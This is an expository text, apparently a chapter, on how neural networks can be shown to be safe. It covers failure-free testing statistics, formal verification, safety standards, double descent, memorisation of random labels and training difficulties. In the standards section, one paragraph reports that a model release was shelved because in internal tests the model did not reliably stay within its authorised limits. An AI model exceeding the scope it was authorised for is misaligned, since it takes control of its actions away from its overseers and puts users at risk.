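Fischer concluded that assessors can assign a failure rate to a network, and that this figure is better founded than estimates for traditional software. This is hard to accept because the calculation depends on the error bars and the input density being correct, and the Questar error bars had already failed on new data. If the true standard deviation in the example is 0.3 while the network still outputs 0.2, the danger line is only two standard deviations away and the probability of an undetected failure is 2.3%, about 17 times as high as it would be at 0.2. Fischer notes that the methods for computing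 error bars assume perfect training data. He thought developers could remove the faults in the data beforehand, but then the safety case depends on their having found every fault.

### How many tests are enough

An assessor who distrusts such calculations can count failures directly. If a network fails on each input with probability p, and the inputs are independent, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the tester needs enough tests that a network at the limit would have passed them all with a probability of at most 5%:

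(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956. Fischer quotes the levels in the table for systems that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted failure probability | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

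A single failure raises the last figure to about 47,400. Even if the network had got all 7,200 samples in the Questar trial right, they would have supported a claim of only about 1 in 2,400. They could not support even that, because scoring the network requires knowing the right answers, and Paven reports that doctors considered it very good if two of them agreed on 80% of a recording. Testing against such a standard cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000, however many tests are run.

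ALVINN processed 30,000 pictures in 20 minutes, but these do not count as 30,000 independent tests because successive pictures of the same road are nearly identical. The target of one wrong answer in 10,000 pictures is also too lenient for such a system, since it would allow one about every seven minutes.

More seriously, the claim covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a network has passed its 30,000 tests, but 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind the tests never included, and it fails on half of those. Its real failure rate is then about 1 in 200, fifty times the limit the tester claimed. ALVINN failed in this way when it swerved on the dirt road. Robertson (1997), introducing a journal issue on safety in *Guest Editorial*, accepted that networks need statistical arguments where exact proof is impractical, and said those arguments have to estimate robustness to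 new inputs in particular.

The requirement is much stricter for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

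Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could reach the target by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The method suits networks even less well, because the usual repair is to retrain with more examples. Retraining can change every weight, so earlier test results no longer apply to the network in use.

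The one exception in their figures is a system that acts rarely but runs quickly in tests. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.32 years. A network that checks one inspection picture a day might qualify, if someone could supply the correct answers for hundreds of millions of test pictures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that the work was prompted by a requirement in some safety-critical systems for fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A Bayesian calculation shows how little a failure-free test supports such a figure. If all failure rates seem equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s).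 A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. To be more confident than this, an assessor must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

This difficulty was not specific to networks, and both pairs of researchers were writing about conventional programs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, still highly recommends statistical testing at the top safety level while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. An assessor of conventional software can get some prior confidence from reading the design, but a network had no design to read. Its assessor therefore depended on tests even for ultra-high reliability, where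 tests are weakest.

### Good performance is not a safety argument

Tim Kelly and Zeshan Kurd at the University of York drew this conclusion a few years after the Lloyd's Register project. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, they wrote that there was still "a complete absence of analytical certification methods" for networks. As a result, industry mostly restricted networks to giving advice in safety-critical work. Kurd and Kelly complained that most research on networks for such work aimed at better generalisation, even though an assessor cannot tell from a lower test error which hazards remain.

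They proposed that a safety case should show that a network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it; that its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil answers that were right before; that it tolerates faulty inputs; and that it never produces a hazardous output, whatever the input. They wanted arguments based on the network's structure as well as on tests, and they thought developers might have to give up some performance to make this possible, for instance by preventing a network from learning after installation.

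The last of the four can sometimes be achieved without understanding the network. If steering by more than 2.5 degrees at speed is dangerous, a few lines of ordinary code can cut off any larger command. But this works only when the output is hazardous in itself. Steering 2 degrees to the left may be right on one road and fatal on another, and a limit on the output can't distinguish between these cases. The assessor then needs to know how the output depends on the input, and formal verification is intended to prove this.

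### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tested. The rectified unit, the usual hidden unit in later networks, makes this possible because it has only two modes, on and off, and is linear in each. It outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, which could be the position of the road's centre in a picture. It has two rectified units,

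h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

and its output, a steering angle in degrees, is y = h₁ − h₂. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The prover carries the limits on the input through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, 2x + 1 is between −1 and 3, and 2x − 1 is between −3 and 1. Replacing negative values with zero puts h₁ between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The output is greatest when h₁ is as large and h₂ as small as possible, so y is at most 3 − 0 = 3.

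This bound is above 2.5, but the network may still be safe. h₁ is 3 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no single input produces both values. The bound is too loose because the calculation treated the two units as independent.

The prover therefore splits the problem into two cases according to the mode of the second unit. If that unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and h₂ is 0. Then h₁ is at most 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, and so is y. If the unit is on, x is at least 0.5, which means that the first unit is on as well. Both are now linear, and

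y = (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) = 2

In both cases y is at most 2, which proves the property for all infinitely many inputs. If the limit had been 1.5 degrees, the same procedure would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.5, where y = 2.

The number of cases makes proof difficult. Two units have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical provers avoid most of these cases by computing tighter bounds, which settle many units without a split. No known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, because researchers have proved that the problem is NP-complete. Proving things about a network can therefore be hard even though, as Morgan and Austin said, the network is simple to describe.

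Early attempts adapted tools made for other software. In 2005 *Symbolic Encoding of Neural Networks using Communicating Automata*, by Su, Bowman and Wyble, translated networks into automata, simple abstract machines that exchange signals, to verify network controllers. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an automatic method that used bounds, as above, for networks with a handful of hidden units. The breakthrough came in 2017, when Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford University presented a program called Reluplex. They applied it to 45 networks from an experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 rectified units. Some of the proofs took many hours. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "no conflict".

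Regardless of their size, these networks were a favourable case for a prover. They had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and their designers had trained them to replace a very large table of correct advice, so people could state in ordinary terms what the networks must never do. The engine project at Aston, which also started from tables, would have suited a prover too.

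An annual competition has tested provers on a common set of problems since 2020. By 2022 the problems included an image network with more than 100 million weights, though at that size the provers could handle only very small changes to a picture. That network still had several hundred thousand times as many units and weights as anyone could have handled in 2010. Kimi K3 is some 20,000 times larger again, and its input is text, for which a range like "between −1 and 1" has little meaning.

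The provers' results about images are also modest. They typically show that no change of brightness below a certain size, at any point of a given picture, alters the network's answer. They don't show that the answer was correct, or that it would be the same for that scene in fog or from another angle. No one can state in mathematics that the network must brake for every pedestrian, because that would require a definition of how pedestrians look. Provers have solved much of the problem that Morgan and Austin expected to be easy, but specification, which they considered hard, remains unsolved.

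### Standards and frontier models

In aviation, the established software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. Nobody can trace a network's weights in this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance concentrates on how developers collect data, train the network and define the conditions in which it may operate. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more autonomous ones for later. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published a specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It sets requirements for data sets and calls for a reasoned argument that the system is safe. Most of this resembles the 1997 guidelines by Nabney and colleagues. The emphasis on process is reasonable when no one can inspect the product fully,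 but it has the same weakness as those guidelines, because a team can follow every step and still have data that omit an important kind of input.

Developers of the largest language models have less on which to base a safety case. A safety case for an engine controller can list the hazards of one machine, while a general model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as for finished models. The weights change at every step of training, so tests of an earlier version provide little evidence about the current one, and a safety case for training would have to rely heavily on the controls around the model.

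The same month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Staying within those limits is close to Kurd and Kelly's demand that a network never produce a hazardous output. People can state this requirement even though they cannot specify the model's whole task.

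Testing was enough for this decision because a few clear failures justify rejecting a system, but accepting one is harder. If a later version completed 30,000 independent tasks without once exceeding its scope, OpenAI could claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for tasks of that kind. A service that handled 100 million such tasks a day could still exceed its scope 10,000 times a day.

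## Whether more parameters make a network generalise worse

Enough clean tests can show that a network seldom fails, but not why a network with thousands of spare weights should pass them. Breiman began his list with this puzzle, and in 1995 the evidence for it was mostly the experience of people who built networks. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, trace the puzzle back to 1991, when Martin and Pittman trained networks to read hand-printed letters and digits and found "only marginal and inconsistent indications that constraining net capacity improves generalization". Controlled experiments followed a few years later.

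### Networks larger than the task requires

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, wanted a task whose best solution they knew, so they generated the data with a network that had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units, one output and random weights. They fed it random inputs, recorded its outputs, and trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on the results. Every new network could in principle have matched the original exactly, with output weights of zero for any spare units. They trained each size ten times from different starting weights, using 500,000 updates per run and no weight decay, early stopping or other protection against overfitting.

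With 2,000 examples, networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training and the test data. Networks with 10 units, the same size as the network that had generated the data, did worse. The result was similar with 20,000 examples. With only 200 examples, networks of all sizes predicted poorly, but those with 30 hidden units and 661 weights had the lowest average test error. Networks with 5 to 9 units did worse than those with 10.

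This does not quite answer Breiman's question, because no network reached zero training error, and the larger ones generalised better mainly because they came closer to it. Lawrence and colleagues thought that the extra weights helped backpropagation get past places where a smaller network would get stuck. They would have expected extra weights to worsen generalisation if the 10-unit networks had been trained perfectly. "Oversized" also meant only larger than the original network. The largest networks had 1,101 weights, so they had more weights than training examples only in the trials with 200 examples.

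A second experiment, on photographs of faces, used far more weights per training example. The task was to recognise ten people from five training pictures each, and the networks had between 7,810 and 18,210 weights, or 156 to 364 per picture. The largest network had the lowest test error, and training all the networks for twice as long changed little. The test set had only 50 pictures, so one mistake counts for two percentage points and small differences between network sizes mean little. Still, the result went against the usual advice to have fewer weights than training examples.

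### Polynomials and networks on the same points

Caruana and colleagues compared networks with polynomials, the standard textbook example of overfitting. They fitted both to 21 points from a sine curve, with noise of up to 0.25 added. A polynomial of order 10 fitted the curve well, but one of order 20 followed the noisy points and was badly wrong between them. A network with one hidden unit and 4 weights was too rigid to fit the curve, and one with two hidden units and 7 weights fitted it well. Networks with 31 and 151 weights also fitted well, although the larger had about seven times as many weights as points.

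So the number of parameters in a model cannot predict overfitting unless one also knows what kind of model it is. However, the comparison is a little unfair to polynomials. A polynomial of order 20 has 21 coefficients, one for each data point, so only one such polynomial fits the data exactly. Caruana and colleagues did not try polynomials with more coefficients than points, and later work on double descent showed that generalisation is often worst at the size where they stopped.

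The training method mattered too. On another artificial curve, training error fell when backpropagation was replaced with conjugate gradient, which reaches a low training error faster, but large networks now overfitted. The resistance to overfitting therefore came from the network and backpropagation together.

They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven further problems, including Pomerleau's road pictures, and used early stopping. They kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, so that the networks could overfit. On three problems, including the road pictures, the largest networks did worse than medium-sized ones, but by so little that it took many trials to confirm the difference. A network slightly too small usually did worse than one far too large.

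To see why, they compared the answers of an 800-unit network during training with those of the best smaller networks. The large network's answers were closest first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit one. Stopping its training early therefore gives roughly what a smaller network would have learned.

### Learning random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues measured how much a large network could memorise, which none of these experiments had done. They took about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories and gave each picture a random category, so that a network could learn the categories only by memorising the one assigned to each picture. They trained Inception, a standard image network, on both the original and the randomised data.

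| Labels | Protection against overfitting | Correct on training pictures | Correct on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Altered copies of pictures, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Real | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images, several networks learned every randomly assigned label, and they also learned the labels of images made of random pixels.

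Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of rectified units and only 2n + d weights can give any chosen answers to n different examples with d inputs. The construction uses d weights to turn each example into a different number, and sorts the examples by that number. The n hidden units have different thresholds, so that the first responds to every example, the second to all but the lowest, and the last only to the highest. The answer for the lowest example then determines the first output weight, the answer for the next determines the second, and so on. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 inputs each, 103,072 weights are enough to produce any list of answers.

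The comparison rules out any explanation of the smaller gap with real labels that applies equally to random ones. Without protection against overfitting, the difference between training and test accuracy was 40 points with real labels and 95 with random ones. The network, the number of pictures and the training method were the same in both cases, so none of these alone can explain the difference, and neither can the VC dimension, which depends only on the network. A guarantee based on such quantities would have to allow for a gap of 95 points, which would put the guaranteed accuracy with real labels at about 4%, although the network reached 60%.

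The same argument applies to uniform stability, a measure of how much the result of training can change when one example is replaced. This measure takes the worst case over all examples, so its value is the same whether the labels are real or random.

The table also suggests that dropout and weight decay are not the main explanation. A network without them still recognised 60% of new pictures, and a network with them still memorised 91% of the random labels. They did help, but the altered copies of pictures, such as cropped ones, helped more.

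Easy training is not a sufficient explanation either. The networks learned random labels with the same settings as real ones, and training took longer by only a small factor. Lawrence and colleagues had good reason to credit easier training in 1996, when no network reached its best possible fit, but their explanation does not carry over to networks that fit all their training data.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the trained weights. A network that has memorised a random list may need larger weights, and its file should be harder to compress, so a compression bound of the kind Wilson favours can cover a network trained on real data without covering this one. The experiment is also compatible with the soft preference for simple rules that Wilson describes. It shows that a network could memorise real pictures, but not that it does so.

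Zhang and colleagues considered small weights as a possible explanation for good generalisation. In a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. But the size of the weights did not predict test error well. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, an extra processing step cut such a model's test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390.

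### Small and noisy data

Image collections are large and have few wrong labels, while statisticians in the 1990s often had a few hundred cases and a lot of noise. Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, therefore tested neural networks on 116 data sets on subjects such as credit, health and agriculture. The median training set had 601 examples and the smallest had 10. They used ten hidden layers of 100 units for every data set, which gave an average of 155 weights per training example. Most of the networks could fit their training data perfectly.

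Random forests, Breiman's method of averaging the predictions of many decision trees, did better than the networks on 72 of the 116 data sets, and their average accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher. Using dropout in the networks reduced the gap to 1.5 points. On one artificial problem, monks-2, the network got 90.3% right and the forest 62.9%, which is below the 65% that comes from always giving the more common answer. A statistician would still have had reason to prefer the forest in most cases. But if 155 weights per example made overfitting inevitable, the gap would have been far larger than two or three points.

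Olson and colleagues also simulated how a network with two inputs fits wrong labels. Every point inside a small circle was labelled positive, as were a random 15% of the points outside it. The network fitted all 400 training points, including the stray positives, and still classified 85% of new points correctly. The best possible rule would get about 86% right by the stated probabilities, although Olson and colleagues put it nearer 90%. The network was wrong in a small region around each stray point but right almost everywhere else.

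They explain this by averaging. They split the last layer of the network into eight smaller networks, each of which fitted the training data perfectly and got 79 to 82% of new points right. The eight made partly different mistakes, so their combination did better than any one of them. This shows that the trained network can be described as an average, but not that averaging is why it generalised. On some of the real data sets, the best of the smaller networks did better than the whole network.

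### Why the error peaks and then falls

In linear regression, extra weights can harm generalisation at first and then stop harming it. The model predicts y = w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p, using the weights that minimise the squared error on n examples. If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and the training values of y contain noise of variance σ², we can calculate how much of this noise gets into the predictions.

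With one weight and many examples, the fitted weight is Σxy/Σx². The noise gives it an error with variance σ²/Σx², or about σ²/n, because the noise in different examples mostly cancels out.

With one example and many weights, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the example exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squares is wⱼ = xⱼy/Σx², where the sum now runs over the p inputs. If y contains an error e, the squared changes in the weights add up to e²/Σx², so the resulting expected squared error in a new prediction is about σ²/p. The noise is spread over many weights, and its effects mostly cancel on a new input.

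With one example and one weight, neither kind of cancelling is possible. The weight is y/x, so if x is 0.1, an error of 1 in y changes the weight by 10. The same problem arises with 100 examples and 100 weights, because the fit must solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns exactly, and some combination of the inputs will hardly vary in the training data. The weights on that combination must become very large to fit the noise, which makes predictions poor for any new input in which the combination is larger.

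If the inputs have a normal distribution, the average squared error that the noise adds is

σ² p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and

σ² n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

Between these limits the average is infinite. The table gives the values for 100 examples and σ² = 1.

| Number of weights | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
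| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Noise adds as little error to a model with 1,000 weights as to one with 10. This part of the error is called variance, and its fall beyond 100 weights is the second descent in double descent.

The bias can still be large. If the true rule depends equally on 1,000 independent inputs, 100 examples determine only 100 combinations of the weights, and the smallest-weights solution misses about 90% of the rule. Noise causes little error in this solution, but its predictions are still poor. Extra weights therefore help only if they also make the true rule easier to express.

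Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, argue that larger models often generalise better because they contain smoother functions that fit the same data. In one example, they fitted ten points using units with random, fixed input weights. Increasing the number of units from 40 to 4,000 reduced the size of the output weights from about 695 to about 159 on their scale and made the fitted curve look much smoother. They also trained similar models on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 units, the models were useless for recognising new digits, but as more units were added, the error fell below that of the best small model.

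They found the same shape in ordinary networks with one trained hidden layer. Training on 4,000 digits with ten outputs gave 40,000 target values, and the peak came at about that many weights, or some 50 hidden units. By this count, some networks that puzzled people around 1990 had not reached the peak. LeCun's zip-code network had 9,760 weights for 72,910 target values, and the first ALVINN had 36,600 for 55,200. The face networks of Lawrence and colleagues were far beyond the peak, with at most 18,210 weights for 500 target values.

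### Earlier sightings of the peak

Physicists had found the peak before Breiman asked his question. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Vallet and two colleagues saw it in 1989 in experiments with artificial data. They kept the number of weights fixed and varied the number of examples. In the formula above, the error added by a model with 100 weights rises from 1.02 to 98 as the number of examples increases from 50 to 98, so more data can make predictions much worse. In 1990 Manfred Opper and his colleagues proved, for certain very large linear models, that the error falls on both sides of the peak. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

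Loog and colleagues also point out that the peak does not always appear. Linear support vector machines showed no peak in Duin's experiments, nor did a related method that Opper's group analysed. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, adds that a different error measure can move the peak away from the point where the number of weights equals the number of examples. Vallet's group had already found that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, helps.

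Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few people noticed the peak. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs or used regularisation, which flattens the peak. People who trained networks stopped early, which also flattens it. The peak is also narrow, so a designer who tried 20, 100 and 500 hidden units could miss it and conclude that larger is simply better. Loog and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with showing double descent in small networks and random forests, which the older work had not covered. The physicists' results explained only linear models, but they would have answered much of Breiman's question by showing that error peaks when the number of weights is close to the number of examples, and that adding many more weights can bring it back down.

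### When fitting noise is harmless

A model can fit noisy answers exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples with noisy answers. One input, with variance 1, determines the true answer, and 100,000 other inputs each have a variance of 0.00001. Of all the solutions that fit the examples exactly, the one with the smallest weights gives the first input about 99% of its correct weight and uses the other inputs to fit the remainder.

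This works because each example's pattern of faint inputs is almost unrelated to any other's. The squares of an example's faint inputs add up to about 1, so small weights on them can correct its answer by the full amount of its noise. That correction changes the prediction for another example by only about 0.3% as much, and all 100 corrections together usually change a new prediction by about 3% of the typical noise.

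In 2020, Peter Bartlett, whose 1996 theorem concerned the size of the weights, and three colleagues worked out the general conditions under which linear regression can fit noise without harm. The true rule must depend on a few strong directions in the data, far fewer than there are examples. The remaining directions must be weak, roughly similar in strength, and far more numerous than the examples. Fitting noise does harm if there are too few weak directions to spread it over, or if their combined strength is so great that they capture part of the true rule.

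Nobody has comparably general conditions for deep networks. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) report training three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training labels wrong. The networks had roughly 4, 9 and 14 million weights, excluding thresholds, and all three eventually fitted the right and wrong labels about equally well. The smallest overfitted and did not recover. The middle one's test loss stopped improving. The largest one's test loss rose while the network learned the wrong labels, then began to fall again after about 7,000 passes through the data.

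Kubo and colleagues found that the later layers of the largest network responded differently to correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures of the same thing, such as frogs. New pictures that the network classified correctly produced responses like those to correctly labelled pictures. This resembles the fingerprints in the linear example, because the network keeps the exceptions apart from the rule. But the middle network separated the two groups about equally well and had no second descent, so separation alone is not enough to produce one. The three networks differed in both depth and width, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

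Whether a network overfits also depends on how error is measured. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) predicts that on well-behaved data a deep network can overfit its loss without making more classification mistakes. For example, if a network assigns more and more probability to the same few wrong answers, its loss can rise while the number of mistakes stays the same.

Benign overfitting is harmless only on average. Zhang and colleagues found that test error on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as they made more of the training labels random, so a network that fits noise still generalises worse. The islands in Olson and colleagues' simulation reduce accuracy only slightly, but the network is reliably wrong inside them.

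### Networks that see their data once

Lawrence and colleagues could not get even small networks to fit their data perfectly. Deep networks and faster computers later made a perfect fit routine, even on random labels. After 2016, researchers therefore had to explain why a network that fits all its training data, including the noise, still predicts well on new data.

Large language models are different because developers often train them for about one pass through the text. Apart from duplicates, each batch is then new to the model, so the model's error on it, measured just before the weights change, is in effect a test error. Training and test error stay close together, and the model has little opportunity to fit the accidental details of particular passages through repetition.

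Such models are not necessarily overparameterised either. At Finzi and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This ratio is higher than Widrow's ten examples per weight, but tokens are not independent examples, and developers choose the ratio to make the best use of computation, not to avoid overfitting. Belkin and colleagues had expected something similar for very large data sets. They estimated that a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many image networks had, and thought the classical U-shaped curve described such cases better.

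One pass through the training data may not remove the puzzle altogether. Kubo and colleagues cite a report of grokking in large language models during training. In grokking, a network that has already fitted its training examples generalises poorly for a long time and then suddenly improves. If that report is right, a model can learn some passages long before it learns the rule behind them, even though its average training and test errors hardly differ.

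The old question applies again when developers train a model on the same text many times or adapt a trained model to a small set of examples. A model with 7 billion weights fine-tuned on 7,000 examples has a million weights per example, compared with at most 364 in the face experiment. However, it starts from weights learned in earlier training rather than random ones, and what it learned then may matter more than the number of weights or examples. Neither the formula for linear regression nor the experiments on small image networks takes that earlier training into account.

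## Why training reaches good solutions

Zhang and colleagues' network learned 95% of about 1.2 million random labels, so backpropagation must have found weights that fit them. Breiman had asked in 1995 why backpropagation does not end in a poor local minimum, which could happen because each step uses only the slope of the error at the current weights. According to Lawrence and colleagues, he had remarked in 1994 that "almost none of the neural net people" seemed to worry about this. Theorists did worry about it, but their results suggested opposite answers.

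### A hard problem for three units

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, all of them threshold units. They proved that deciding whether any weights get every example in a given list right is NP-complete. A method that did this quickly for every list could therefore be used to quickly solve many famous problems with no known fast method.

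The proof turns one of those problems into a training set. Suppose a teacher wants to divide three pupils into two groups so that neither of the cliques {1, 2} and {2, 3} ends up entirely in one group. The points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), one for each pupil, are labelled no. The origin is labelled yes, and so are (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), one for each clique. Each of the two hidden units cuts off part of the space with a flat plane, and together the planes must cut off every no point without cutting off any yes point. If one plane cut off both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) but not the origin, it would also cut off (1,1,0), which is a yes point. Different planes must therefore cut off the points for pupils 1 and 2, and the teacher can group the pupils by which plane cuts off their points. A few extra examples force the output unit to use the planes in this way. Three pupils are easy to divide, but nobody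 knows a fast method that always works for hundreds.

The theorem is compatible with easy training in practice. Unless all NP-complete problems are easy, every fast method will fail on some training sets, but those sets may not include road pictures. The theorem also applies only to a network chosen in advance, and Blum and Rivest pointed out that a problem hard for one network may be easy for another. For one variant of their network, adding the product of every pair of inputs as an extra input lets a single unit fit the same examples, and a standard method finds its weights quickly. With 16 inputs, this takes 120 extra ones. Finding the weights for Zhang and colleagues' construction, which has one hidden unit for each example, likewise takes little more than sorting. The hard task is finding a perfect fit with a network that is barely large enough, which engineers seldom need to do.

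Blum and Rivest left open whether the result holds for smooth units. DasGupta (1994) extended it to one kind of continuous unit, but noted that for some S-shaped units the problem is trivial. DasGupta (1995) added that the problem becomes tractable if the number of inputs is fixed.

### Many local minima, or none

Even a single unit can have an error surface with many local minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that n examples with d inputs can produce (n/d)ᵈ of them, with n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25, and 100 examples with ten inputs can produce ten billion.

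A unit with one weight w and two training examples is enough to show how this happens. The unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). For x = 10 the output should be 0.55, which requires w = 0.02. For x = 0.7 it should be 0.25, which requires w to be about −1.57. The squared error has a minimum near each of these weights, about 0.06 near the first and 0.30 near the second. Between them the error rises to about 0.32, so gradient descent that starts at w = −1 ends at the second, worse minimum. This minimum exists because, at weights near −1.57, the input of 10 puts the unit on the flat end of its curve, so the first example hardly affects the slope of the error.

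Auer and colleagues proved that a single unit has no poor minima if it can fit its examples exactly. They also noted that its error surface is shaped like a single bowl under a different error measure, based on the logarithm of the probability the unit gives to the right answer. Most classifiers now use this measure, but the guarantee does not extend to networks with hidden layers. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data produce many minima.

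In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Baldi and Hornik had shown the opposite for linear networks with one hidden layer, which have no poor local minima. The best solutions all compute the same function, and every other level point is a saddle point, from which the error falls in at least one direction. The two-weight network described earlier, with E = ½(s − ab)², has a saddle point at a = b = 0. If s is positive, increasing both weights together lowers the error, while moving them in opposite directions raises it.

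Baldi and Hornik noted that many simulations had led people to think local minima were harmless, but no analytical result supported this. Their own result supported it only for linear networks. Baldi also warned that the many saddle points might slow training, since fewer directions lead out of those with lower error. Kawaguchi, in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, later extended the result to linear networks of any depth, but found worse saddle points in deeper ones. For example, a network with three weights a, b and c in a row has error ½(s − abc)², where s is the target for their product. At a = b = c = 0, this error surface has no curvature in any direction.

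Other results of the period covered special cases. According to *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), Gori and Tesi gave conditions in 1992 that guarantee training reaches the best solution, including at least as many inputs as training patterns and fewer units in each successive layer. ALVINN met the first of these conditions, with 960 inputs for 200 stored pictures, but not the second, because it had 5 hidden units and 30 outputs. In 1989, Brady and colleagues showed that backpropagation can fail to separate two classes even when a straight line could separate them.

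### A product of ten small numbers

Training can also fail without reaching a local minimum. To find how the error depends on a weight in an early layer, backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each layer between that weight and the output. Each factor is the slope of a unit's curve times the weight of a connection. The usual S-shaped curve of 1990, y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has the slope y(1 − y), which is at most 0.25. In a row of ten such units with weights of 1, the product is at most

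0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one millionth. A step size that suits the last layer therefore leaves the first layer almost unchanged. With a single hidden layer the loss is small, which may be one reason why it took time to notice the problem.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* explains that larger weights do not cure it, because they drive the units to the flat ends of their activation curves. With a weight of 8 and an output of 0.98, the error passed back through a unit is multiplied by 0.98 × 0.02 × 8, or about 0.16. A larger step size does not help either, since it leaves the ratio between the gradients in early and late layers the same.

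Hochreiter studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their earlier responses back in, so that ten time steps act like ten layers. In one task, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. A conventional training method succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a gap of 4 symbols, but in none with a gap of 10, even after 5 million sequences. Long Short-Term Memory, a design with units that pass the error back undiminished, succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 after about 5,000 sequences.

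Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that the problem goes beyond a poor choice of curve. For a network to store a fact reliably despite noise, small disturbances to its stored state must die out. The gradient measures the effect of these small changes, so it dies out too. They used a single unit that feeds its output x back to itself and computes tanh(wx). With w = 1.25, it has stable states at about x = 0.71 and x = −0.71, so it can store one bit. Near either state, each time step multiplies a small change by w(1 − x²), or about 0.62, so less than a ten-thousandth of the change remains after 20 steps.

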